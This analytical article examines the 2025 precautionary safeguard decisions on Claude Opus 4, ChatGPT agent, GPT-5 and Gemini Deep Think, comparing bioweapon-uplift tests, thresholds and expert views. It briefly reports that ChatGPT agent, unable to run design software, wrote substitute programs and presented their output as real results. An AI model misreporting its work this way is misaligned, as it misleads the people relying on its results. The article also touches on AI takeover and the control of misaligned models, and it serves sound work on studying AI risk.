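# "Cannot rule out": what precautionary safeguard decisions show about the gap between useful and dangerous AI

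## What is the gap between useful and dangerous AI, and what does "cannot rule out" mean?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Knowledge that makes a model helpful to a vaccine researcher can also help someone build a biological weapon, so the companies that develop the most capable models test new ones for dangerous abilities before release. In 2025 two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, though neither company claimed to have shown that they would.

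If developers begin to doubt that their models are safe at about the time the models become good at science, the gap in capability between useful and dangerous AI may be small. Whether these decisions support that conclusion depends on what the companies meant by "cannot rule out", which in turn depends on how they defined danger and tested for it.

### Useful level, danger level and gap

Suppose a single number measures how capable a model is. For a given kind of valuable work, such as research in molecular biology, the useful level, U, is the lowest capability at which a model can do that work. For a given severe harm, the danger level, D, is the lowest capability at which a model without safeguards would add substantially to the risk. The gap is D − U. If it is large, developers can build a model that does the work and poses little of the danger. If it is close to zero, models become useful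 and dangerous at about the same capability, and if it is negative, they become dangerous before they become useful.

The gap between useful and dangerous AI is always between a specific use and a specific danger. Models could draft a decent business letter long before anyone worried that they might help with weapons, but we can't infer from that how large the gap is between useful and dangerous virology.

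The width of the gap matters to people who hope to use AI to make later AI safe. In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. Such systems could automate research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), harden the world's software against attack, or develop cheap diagnostics and better disease surveillance. Carlsmith argues that a pause in AI development would achieve more inside the sweet spot than before it, because very capable AI systems could do safety work during the pause.

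He is not confident that the sweet spot exists. On what he calls the "no sweet spot" view, any system able to help that much could also take over, and he adds in a footnote that the ability to take over might even come first. He also worries that a fairly wide gap would be of little use if developers crossed it in a few months. And he concedes that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race to the edge of danger and stop at the last moment.

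Carlsmith's danger level differs from the one defined above because it depends on the countermeasures people have taken. He asks whether AI systems could disempower humanity given those countermeasures, so better ones widen his sweet spot. Company thresholds, by contrast, describe what a model could do with its safeguards off.

The single scale is a simplification in either case. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay called it an obvious one, though reasonable in a toy model. Tests of real models partly support the objection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that, among several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 tested during training, some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises a related problem with pretraining loss, the most obvious candidate for a universal scale.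 Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in the skills that make them useful or dangerous.

### How company safety policies work

Anthropic published a policy for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By late 2025, twelve companies had such policies. They mostly follow an if-then pattern. A company sets a capability threshold by describing an ability that would make a model much riskier. The threshold is in effect the company's own estimate of what level is dangerous. The company commits to certain safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, and tests its models to see which do.

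The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force in May 2025, which the company rewrote the following February, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until that May, all of Anthropic's models had run under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse harmful requests and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. The stricter ASL-3 requires Anthropic to show that its defences withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that criminal groups, terrorists and most other attackers would be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The policy leaves ASL-4, meant for even more dangerous models, largely undefined.

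Anthropic tested models in stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had examined in full. A model qualified if there had been a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in methods for drawing abilities out of a model. It then needed a full assessment. The assessors had to map the likely routes to harm, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it than they had, and forecast how the results might change before the next round. They used versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the model or "jailbreak" it, that is, trick it into dropping its restrictions. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then made the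 decision.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, and it commits to halting development until it has worked out what they should be.

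OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. If the results leave doubt, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group weighs the scores alongside any other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

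### What the biological thresholds say

Both thresholds at issue in 2025 concern people with little training. Anthropic's is CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (for instance, an undergraduate science degree) to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic imagines attackers who have money and up to a year, but start with no specialist expertise. It compares what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023.

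OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is the point where a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who want to create known biological or chemical threats. The assistance is judged against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

Both companies are therefore concerned with uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with a stated set of other tools. A model does not cross the threshold just by giving correct answers about pathogens that a determined student could have found in a library. Anthropic compares its models with a fixed baseline, the world of 2023, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what competitors already offer. Anthropic chose a fixed year to see how much risk the current generations of models create.

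Neither wording includes a number for how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and said it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' policies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers complained that thresholds often rest on subjective words with no measurable condition, and found that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions. The danger level that defines one end of the gap is therefore unclear even before anyone runs a test.

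### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the zone between them

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document that describes the model's testing. Most of the dangerous-capability tests it describes were rule-out tests. These cover skills that a dangerous model would need, so a low enough score shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has reached the threshold. It has a higher bar, and it is much harder to run because it usually requires a trial with human participants.

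A high score on a rule-out test leaves open whether a model is dangerous. A learner who fails the written part of a driving exam is not ready for the road, but one who passes may still be unable to drive. Similarly, if a model answers hard questions about virology, we can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that knowledge, but it may or may not be able to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work.

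Anthropic's limits for one experiment left a wide range of results that would be inconclusive. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with a Claude model as well. Anthropic judged that the risk would stay acceptable if access to the model multiplied scores by no more than 2.8, and that a factor of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. A factor of 4 would support neither conclusion. The limits were themselves cautious guesses, because Anthropic considered written plans much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

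By February 2026, Anthropic was calling this middle region a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower studies had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

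"Cannot rule out" describes a model in this zone. The phrase is about the state of the evidence, so a model can be in the zone because the evidence is poor as well as because its capability is high. Anthropic had this problem with CBRN-4, its next biological threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross it, but with less confidence than it wanted, in large part because its staff knew little about such programmes and what those programmes lack.

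### The burden of proof

Anthropic's policy had a strict rule for models in the zone. A model could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the assessment showed that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. If staff were "unable to make the required showing", the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic repeated in its May 2025 announcement that the higher safeguards were mandatory for models that reached a threshold and for models that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards on this basis, without a finding that the model has reached it.

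The rule also requires a margin, so being just below the threshold is not enough. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, and it allowed for the chance that someone might steal a model and improve it in the months after testing. An earlier version of the policy specified a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it judged that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the margin should be.

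OpenAI's rules on threshold decisions contain no equally explicit default. The Safety Advisory Group may find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI is cautious in other ways. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

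A precautionary activation also partly reflects a company's planning. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, before determining whether its next leading model needed the stronger protections, the company decided to apply them so that it could practise using them and improve them.

### The argument from doubt to a narrow gap

With these terms in place, the inference from the 2025 decisions to a narrow gap has four steps:

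1. Companies could not exclude that certain models were dangerous.
2. A failure to exclude danger is a sign that a model is near the danger level.
3. The same models were only just becoming useful.
4. Therefore the gap between useful and dangerous AI is narrow, or narrowing.

The companies' doubts are on record, but only for particular models and mainly for one kind of danger. Whether doubt is a sign that a model is close to a dangerous threshold is more contentious, and Anthropic's own statements offer support for both views. A footnote to its 2025 policy warned that there could be a long period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. Looking back in 2026, Anthropic wrote that in some cases its models had clearly approached the thresholds, though it remained unsure whether they had passed them.

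Whether the models were only just useful depends on the use. A model may be years past the useful level for programming help but well short of the radical contribution to safety research that Carlsmith has in mind. A single decision about a single model could at most support the conclusion that the gap was narrow at the time, not that it was narrowing.

A narrow gap between useful biology and biological misuse also would not show that AI able to transform safety research is nearly able to take over, because the two dangers are of different kinds. The biological thresholds concern misuse, in which a person does the harm with the model's help, while Carlsmith's sweet spot concerns AI systems that act against people of their own accord. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for the two. For malicious users, it plans refusals, monitoring and restricted access. For a "misaligned" model, one that causes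 the harm itself, it plans oversight of the model's actions and limits on what it can reach.

In AI research, the useful level of capability and the dangerous level are hard to separate even in theory. Anthropic's threshold for this field, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that reached it could, by definition, do valuable work. Anthropic required ASL-3 security for such a model and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

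## What did Anthropic and OpenAI decide in 2025, and on what evidence?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never applied to a model before, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had passed the biological threshold, but could not clearly rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, and in August it did the same with GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported a similar doubt about one of its models on 1 August.

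The argument for a narrow gap begins with the claim that companies could not exclude danger, and that claim depends on these decisions. In each case the test results were mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI also acted because they wanted safeguards working before a later model needed them, a reason that had little to do with the scores.

### Anthropic's reasons

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and staff expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company therefore decided to use ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model, partly for practice and partly, according to its report on the new safeguards, to have them ready before they were required.

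We can't infer much about Opus 4 from its ASL-3 safeguards alone. Anthropic's policy allows it to use a higher standard when it isn't sure a model needs one, and the company kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. We learn more from Anthropic's claim that it tried to rule out the danger and could not. Anthropic later attributed this inability to its models' improving scores on its tests.

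Staff tested many snapshots of both models, some with safety training and some without. Because the snapshots had different strengths, they put every snapshot's scores into one report. A second internal team criticised the report before the company's leaders made their decision.

Anthropic's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. Outsiders can therefore examine the company's doubt only about biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on work by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, but those results are secret.

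### The planning trial

The two-day planning trial was the experiment closest to the threat. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 members, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Participants could use the models' extended reasoning mode and research tools, and any other software, but got no hints about how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would have to get right.

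The internet-only group scored 25% on average (± 13 percentage points), the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (± 11), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Anthropic therefore put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7, which the company had tested in an earlier round, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. Every participant made critical failures.

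Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below 2.8, the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable. But the policy required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic judged that 2.53 was too close. That cautious reading is easy to defend, since the groups had ten or fewer members.

The upper limit was a less practical guide because five times the internet-only average would have been 125%, which even a group of perfect planners could not have reached. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. Opus 4 did not reach that either, as it raised the average by 38 percentage points.

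Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the result in stronger terms in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models. His description is fair to the averages, but it omits the failures in every group and that the result was within the acceptable range.

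The trial was small, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, lists Anthropic as the only one to have reported a trial of this kind.

### Where the other tests disagreed

Anthropic also tested its models on several sets of questions and tasks without human participants. The table shows the main results relevant to the ASL-3 decision, with the planning trial for comparison.

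| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (multiple of internet-only score) | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Concern at 27 | 17 | 17 |
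| Virology questions with images | Concern at the expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Everyday laboratory skills, four parts | Concern at human level on all four | Near human level on three | Human level on three |

The most worrying results came from the two long virology tasks, which Anthropic built with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. In each task, a model had five attempts to work through a complex project on its own, doing design work on a computer and writing laboratory protocols. A score under 50% would rule out the dangerous capability, a score over 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would call for further evaluation.

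Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in line, and 0.72 on the second, between the two lines. Anthropic wrote that the two results increased its level of concern, but it did not treat the first score as enough to show that the model had reached the threshold. It had some reason not to, because the models had improved mainly on the design part of the tasks and much less on the protocols, which are closer to what an amateur would struggle with in the lab.

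The results on the knowledge questions suggested the opposite. Staff at Deloitte had written 33 questions about sensitive steps in weapons development and put them to novices, people with a relevant degree, and experts with doctorates. Anthropic's threshold for concern was a model matching or beating the experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 did so on 17, while Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Claude model had each done so on 18, so by this measure there had been no progress. Anthropic gave the result little weight because people had marked the answers by hand and their marks varied a good deal.

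A third test was saturated and no longer gave evidence either way. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images, and human experts average 22.1% on it. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at that average, but Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and nobody could say whether the difference mattered.

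Anthropic tested everyday laboratory skills with LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that the research organisation FutureHouse developed to measure how well AI handles ordinary biological research. Anthropic used four parts of it and would have been concerned if a model reached human level on all of them. Opus 4 did so on three (understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning) but did much worse than people at interpreting figures. That weakness kept it below the threshold for concern, but it would also frustrate a biologist doing legitimate research, so on this test the same scores measure both danger and usefulness.

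Another test examined whether models could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on the orders they receive. Each model managed some of the steps, but none completed the task.

Anthropic also consulted specialists. Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but still made critical errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. These judgements are hard to check because neither the conversations nor the experts' full reports are public, but they drew on long exchanges that a question set cannot reproduce.

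Anthropic conceded that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It was also unsure how much the skills people can learn only through hands-on laboratory work matter compared with book knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought these skills were important, but some thought their importance as a barrier might be exaggerated. If it is exaggerated, the failures in laboratory protocols are less reassuring than they seem.

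In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out the ASL-3 danger, but it was much more confident that it could rule out the ASL-4 one, which is help to state programmes or to experts designing new threats. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on questions about creative biological engineering and scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational tasks. A bioengineering expert who tested Opus 4 for two days found no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7.

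### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the long virology tasks. Both scores fall between the thresholds, where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Yet the company concluded that it had ruled out the need for ASL-3.

It explained those two scores by saying that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line. That is true, but the policy required showing that a model was safe, and the lower line was the relevant one for that. The report on the safeguards goes further, describing Sonnet 4's improvements as modest and saying they "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

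Other evidence was in the model's favour. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70, only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7's and far below 2.8. Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. A sensible assessor might give those findings more weight than two scores in the lower half of an ambiguous range. But the trial had used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic said it would do more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

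Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows that "cannot rule out" was a judgment about the evidence as a whole. Sonnet 4 also scored above a rule-out line, as did Sonnet 3.7 on the saturated virology test, yet neither needed ASL-3. Opus 4 scored above a rule-in line, but Anthropic did not announce that it had crossed the threshold. Someone had to decide how to weigh the tests against one another, and the published material does not include a formula for doing so. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg started from Anthropic's statement and asked how the company had reached its conclusion.

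Kaplan acknowledged that the decision involved judgement. In remarks to TIME that Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* reproduces, he said that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" and was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". "Close" goes beyond the formal finding, which was about the evidence, because it makes a claim about how near Opus 4 was to being risky. The planning trial and the higher of the virology scores support that claim, but the knowledge questions do not.

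### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had warned of its decision in June 2025, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its models at the time, including o3, were still below the threshold, though many already had early versions of the safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people might make biological weapons.

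ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. This version of ChatGPT can carry out long tasks by itself, browsing websites, running code and assembling reports from many sources. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's reason was that several recent improvements could together take a model over the High threshold, even if each might look minor in isolation. ChatGPT agent was only a small improvement on earlier models, but those were already "on the cusp" of High.

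This is a good argument for caution. If a company only compares each new model with the last one, it may find little change each time and not notice that its models have crossed a threshold. For the same reason, Anthropic was only weakly reassured when Opus 4 performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 on one of its ASL-4 tests. But we can't tell from this argument where the threshold is. If no single step marks the crossing, a company could as reasonably have acted one model earlier or later.

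OpenAI's own tests show how small the latest step was. On 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than previous models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. (The questions came from SecureBio, in an easier format than the one Anthropic used, hence the higher human score.)

OpenAI also asked the models to explain in their own words what had gone wrong in 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. For comparison, it tested 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier model, but below the median scientist's 42% and the scientists' consensus score of 54%. Results for models that can browse are hard to interpret because the models may find the answers online. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above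 the median scientist, but lowered the figure after doing more to remove contaminated results.

A third set of questions covered know-how that people normally gain only by working in the field. OpenAI had never published these questions, so models could not look up the answers. All the models beat 63%, the score that put a PhD-level expert in the top fifth, but none reached the consensus score of 80%. ChatGPT agent therefore beat only the expert scores that older models had already beaten.

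On a set of longer questions about biological threats, ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% on every stage of the process. OpenAI concluded that models with web access seemed able to gather relevant information on all the stages. It gave no expert score for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 20% is high.

### What outside experts found

SecureBio gave OpenAI some evidence of a real change in capability. Eight SecureBio staff tested a version of ChatGPT agent without safety training and found it about as good as o3 at most tasks, but better at tasks that require finding and combining information from many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

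Their clearest figure comes from World-Class Biology, a test that experienced biologists wrote to cover knowledge few scientists have. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen these ten because they depended on a thorough literature search and o3 usually got them wrong. The comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT agent was better at searching. It doesn't show how much better the model was at biology in general, and with ten questions, a couple of lucky answers would substantially change the result.

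The advantage disappeared where searching was of little use. SecureBio also tried 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, and ChatGPT agent failed them too. It scored below o3 on two other question sets, about human pathogens and molecular biology, apparently because a product change during testing made it answer after a few seconds instead of doing lengthy research. In one practical task, it could not get a piece of biological design software to run, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as real results. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours were more impressed. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle several connected requests at once.

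OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with an unprotected version. On average, they gave it about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. They thought it answered questions about as well as an expert in the subject but was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself.

The specialists saw substantial potential for uplift, but mostly for people who were already well trained, such as graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a partly experienced person. The specialists worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

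OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant background, but the expert panel thought graduate students were likely to benefit most. The panel was therefore describing a model that is dangerous in a somewhat different way than the threshold specifies, or useful to a somewhat different group. Graduate students are also the people who would use such a model for legitimate research.

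A separate group of experts from Signature Science examined the more serious possibility that the model might help design new biological threats. They found that it summarised the published literature well but gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources, and they rated none of their conversations with it as Critical.

### OpenAI's novice study

OpenAI listed seven evaluations as evidence of biological capability, none of which was a controlled trial with novices. The company did run such a trial, but reported it among the tests of its safeguards.

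The participants were contractors with a background in science or engineering other than biology. After at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, each took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one on a toxin and the other on a bacterium. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers, and markers gave partial credit.

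On the toxin quiz, people averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the bacterium quiz, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Each group had between 33 and 48 people, several times as many as the groups in Anthropic's trial. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread). It found no sign of an effect that large on either quiz, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

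This study cannot show whether the model falls below the threshold, although at first sight it is stronger evidence of safety than anything else in either company's material. The threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards, but participants used a version with safeguards on, including training to refuse dangerous requests and a system that blocks dangerous answers. If novices gained nothing, the model may have been unable to help them, or its safeguards may have prevented it from doing so. OpenAI used the study only as some extra reassurance that novices could not easily obtain dangerous help from the finished product.

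In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, participants used models without safeguards, worked for up to two days instead of an hour, and wrote whole plans. The difference between 2.53 times and roughly no improvement therefore does not mean that Opus 4 was much more dangerous than ChatGPT agent.

### How staff and the press described the decision

OpenAI's employees described the risk in more alarming terms than the system card did. Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, 2025) that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that it might have been true in 2024 that models only repeat what people can find by searching, but it no longer was. He called the risk "very real". He also said he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

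A person can be unsure whether a danger exists and still think it reckless to ignore, especially when the possible harm is a pandemic. The strength of such language depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, so it is a poor guide to how capable the model was.

Nolan quoted these qualifications accurately, but wrote elsewhere that the High classification means the model can provide meaningful assistance to novices. That ability defines the threshold, and OpenAI had said only that it would treat the model as if it met the threshold, because it had no proof either way. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the model was known to have this capability.

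### GPT-5

GPT-5, a system of several models, came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The decision concerned gpt-5-thinking, the model that reasons at length before it answers. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI again wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, and that the model remained "on the cusp". OpenAI treated it as High primarily to prepare for later updates to gpt-5-thinking, which might be more capable, and this time did not cite an accumulation of small steps.

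SecureBio tested GPT-5 on five sets of questions. The results for four of them follow, with scores for o3 and human experts where SecureBio had them.

| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
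| World-Class Biology | no figure | 44.1% | 47.6% |

GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on three of these and slightly better on the fourth. Both did far better than the experts. SecureBio also tested versions of both models without safety training on longer tasks, and again found them about equal. On a virology design task, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830.

OpenAI's own tests gave much the same result. Because the answers to older questions might have been in the models' training data, the company had asked scientists to write down 52 protocols from their own laboratory work and invent three realistic mistakes for each. GPT-5 scored highest at finding and fixing these mistakes, one percentage point above o3. On the older test of know-how, o3 still scored highest.

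In June, OpenAI said that o3 was below the High threshold, but in August it treated a model with nearly identical biology scores as High. The scores therefore don't explain the change. OpenAI said it wanted to be ready for its next update, which makes sense for a company that had just built new safeguards and would gain little by switching them off between releases. It's also possible that o3 was in the doubtful region all along, as the July remark that earlier models were on the cusp suggests.

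On either account, the date a company first applies a label is a poor estimate of when models acquired the ability. A comparison of when OpenAI's models became dangerous and when they became useful might be off by several months if it uses July or August 2025 as the first date, even if the second date is right.

### Google DeepMind's warning

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At the time, a model would reach the relevant level if it could significantly assist a person with few resources, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google measures that increase against what the person could do without any generative AI. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", at which a model may be approaching the critical level.

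On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that Deep Think, a new version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the alert threshold. The company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level and needed more study to decide. It said it had added safeguards as a precaution.

Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models, but they did not consistently get a user past all the difficult steps. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice, which would seriously handicap an amateur.

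The main reasons for the alert were the model's general capabilities and the opinion of 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. For a set of attack scenarios, they estimated how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Deloitte's specialists had said much the same about Opus 4. In both cases the experts were judging parts of a long process that an attacker would have to complete in full.

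Google later made this kind of doubt a formal category. By November 2025, its assessments included a margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. When Google could not show that a model was below a critical level, it gave the model the status "cannot rule out" and added safeguards to match.

Deep Think is the only model in this group whose developer soon announced whether it had reached the critical level. In November, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did significantly better on a test of laboratory skills, did not even reach the alert threshold for these weapons, though Google kept the precautionary safeguards. The newer model may have stayed below the threshold partly because Google had revised its framework in September to look more directly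 at the additional harm a model could be expected to cause in the real world, and less at its capability in isolation.

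## What does a failure to rule out danger show about a model?

As the Deep Think case shows, a company may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability that its model turns out not to have. The more often testers would have the same doubt about models well short of the danger level, the less that doubt supports the claim that a model is near it.

Testers may fail to rule out danger for four reasons, and only the first is about the model itself. The model may have come closer to the threshold. The tests may be saturated, so that safe and dangerous models both score above the line. The threshold may be too vague for any result to show whether a model has crossed it. Or a trial may have had too few participants to tell an acceptable result from an unacceptable one.

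### Rising capability, saturated tests and vague thresholds

The best evidence that a model has come closer to a threshold is a clear improvement over an earlier model on the same test. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 in the planning trial and on both long virology tasks, so rising capability was probably one reason for Anthropic's doubt. But a model can be much closer to a threshold than its predecessor and still be far from it.

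Whether a score falls above or below a fixed threshold is less informative, because it depends on how testers score repeated attempts. Anthropic found that Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average on a set of questions about creative biological engineering, but 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. The company preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. Yet the virology scores that worried it most counted each model's best result in five attempts. A novice who could not pick out the best attempt would get less help from Opus 4 than its virology score of 0.83 suggests.

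Saturation is a different problem, and people disagree about which tests it affects. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The highest score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and the questions had been checked too carefully for half of them to be faulty. Both sides have a point, because the test could still show that one model was better than another but could no longer rule out danger. Nobody knew which score above the expert average would indicate that a model was dangerous.

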